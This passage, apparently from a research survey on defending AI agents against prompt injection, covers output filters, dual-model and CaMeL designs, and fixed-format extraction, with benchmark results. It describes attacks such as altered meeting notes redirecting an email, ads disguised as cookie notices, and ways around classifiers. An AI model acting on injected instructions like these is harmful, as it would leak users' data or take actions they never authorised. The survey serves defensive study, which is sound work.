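The output filter is ordinary application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. The two configurations that included it leaked nothing in six runs of 500 rounds. (The paper reports these as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.) The input classifier was the first defence to fail. The classifier and the model it protected were both Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they may well have shared weaknesses.

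The filter's task was unusually easy because it had a list of what to look for. No such list exists for the ways a summary could recommend a restaurant, or for the harmful tool calls an agent could make. The scoring also favours the filter, since both check for exact matches. A reply that spelled out a secret letter by letter would get past the filter and count as a failed attack, even though the attacker would have the secret.

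Only output filtering prevented every measured leak. The last row shows the other defences combined, without the output filter. They leaked fragments in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but the highest score was 0.10, too low for even one complete secret, although each of these defences had failed when used alone.

### Separating the planner from untrusted text

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend designing an agent so that untrusted input can't trigger a consequential action once the agent has read it. The simplest of their six design patterns lets a model choose from a fixed list of actions without receiving the results. The others allow more, but all six restrict what the agent can do, so a successful injection can do less harm.

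Willison proposed an influential version, the dual-model pattern, in 2023. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them. Summarising the hotel's email takes four steps:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
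2. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it under a name, such as VAR1.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

The privileged model receives only the names VAR1 and VAR2. The hotel can still get its restaurant into the summary, but it can't make the assistant delete the user's emails. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses the pattern formally, concludes that an injection can't add tool calls and can only make an answer wrong. Unlike the checks in earlier sections, this pattern doesn't require the auxiliary model to resist or detect attacks.

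Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. A wrong answer can also be dangerous.

### CaMeL and the use of data

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then carries out the planned action and sends the document to the attacker.

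Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a Google DeepMind system in which a privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. As the program runs, software tags each piece of data with its source and who may read it, so an address extracted from untrusted notes is also untrusted. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the security policies as Python functions that run at each tool call, so no model has to decide whether the notes contain an injection. For example, an email policy might allow messages to a known address automatically but require the user's approval for any other.

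The tags have to follow decisions as well as data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives an example in which a plan takes one of two branches depending on an answer about private notes. If the plan sends the attacker an email in only one branch, the attacker learns something about the notes from whether it arrives. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a simpler fault in CaMeL, which treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into a longer piece of text.

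*The LLMbda Calculus* also measures how CaMeL affects task completion, by running AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 32 of 48 runs with the policies off and 18 with them on. No attack succeeded in any finished run with the policies on, but only one of 240 succeeded with them off. In about two-thirds of the pairings of user task and attack, the attack needed a step that a plan for the user's task would never contain, so separating the two models was usually enough. The policies guarantee more than the separation does, but on this benchmark they prevented very few attacks and greatly reduced the number of completed tasks.

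The same paper proposes a rival agent, Randori, which completed 36 of the 48 runs. Its planner can approve a particular use of untrusted data before the agent reads any of it. With GPT-5.2, two of 432 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. As with the installation guide, the user had authorised the agent to do whatever the document said.

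Planning in advance is harder when the agent operates a computer screen, because the planner can't see the screen. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo. Their adaptation of CaMeL kept at most 57% of leading models' performance. Attackers can also influence which branch of its plan the agent follows, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the agent expects to close.

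### Fixed-format extraction

Some tasks can't work if the planner gets no information from the untrusted text. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model return numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, but no free text. For each product review, for example, the model returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The shopping agent then uses the median scores. A review with an injected instruction can distort its own scores, but the instruction can't reach the agent. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, since a long enough list of numbers could encode a message.

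The attack success rate fell to zero in all three applications, from 31.7% for shopping, 63.0% for scheduling meetings and 98.9% for fixing software bugs. The table compares the drop in completed tasks with the drop under CaMeL.

| Design and task | Completed without the restriction | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's policies, banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| Fixed formats, shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% |
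| Fixed formats, scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixed formats, fixing bugs | 68.3% | 45.0% |

A fixed format can hold a meeting time without loss, but it drops much of the useful information in a bug report, which is in the explanation. To keep injections out, the format also has to exclude all free text. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an agent that passes on summaries in JSON, a structured format whose fields can contain ordinary sentences, and 63.7% of injections still got into the summaries.

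Nikolić and colleagues apply the same idea to web pages. They hide reviews, comments and other untrusted parts from the agent, which can query a quarantined model about them and get answers in a fixed format. On 100 tasks across ten test websites, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On the software site GitLab, where some tasks needed free-text answers, the agents recovered their full performance once a user could approve those answers, but this brings back the problem of users getting tired of reviewing approval requests.

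The guarantee also depends on labelling the untrusted parts correctly. When a model labelled them automatically, it missed 5.8% of the groups of page elements on Booking and 8.5% on GitLab. Even with perfect labels, if an agent has to choose among several listings, an attacker can use false claims in one listing to trick the quarantined model into answering that it is the right one.

### What developers and public bodies say

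Anthropic trains Claude on simulated web pages that contain injections, and it also scans incoming content and checks Claude's actions. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the extension blocks an action that doesn't match the user's request. In a test first developed for the extension's pilot, no attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the probes and classifiers. The test therefore can't show how much protection those checks add for current models.

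Other results suggest that there are still attacks for these checks to catch. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk.

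Google's Chrome browser relies more on separation. According to Nikolić and colleagues, the browser limits its agent to data from sites relevant to the task, and another model vets each of the agent's actions. That model is isolated from web content, so a page can't give it instructions directly. Meta offers developers its LlamaFirewall framework, which includes Prompt Guard 2.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and NIST are similarly cautious.
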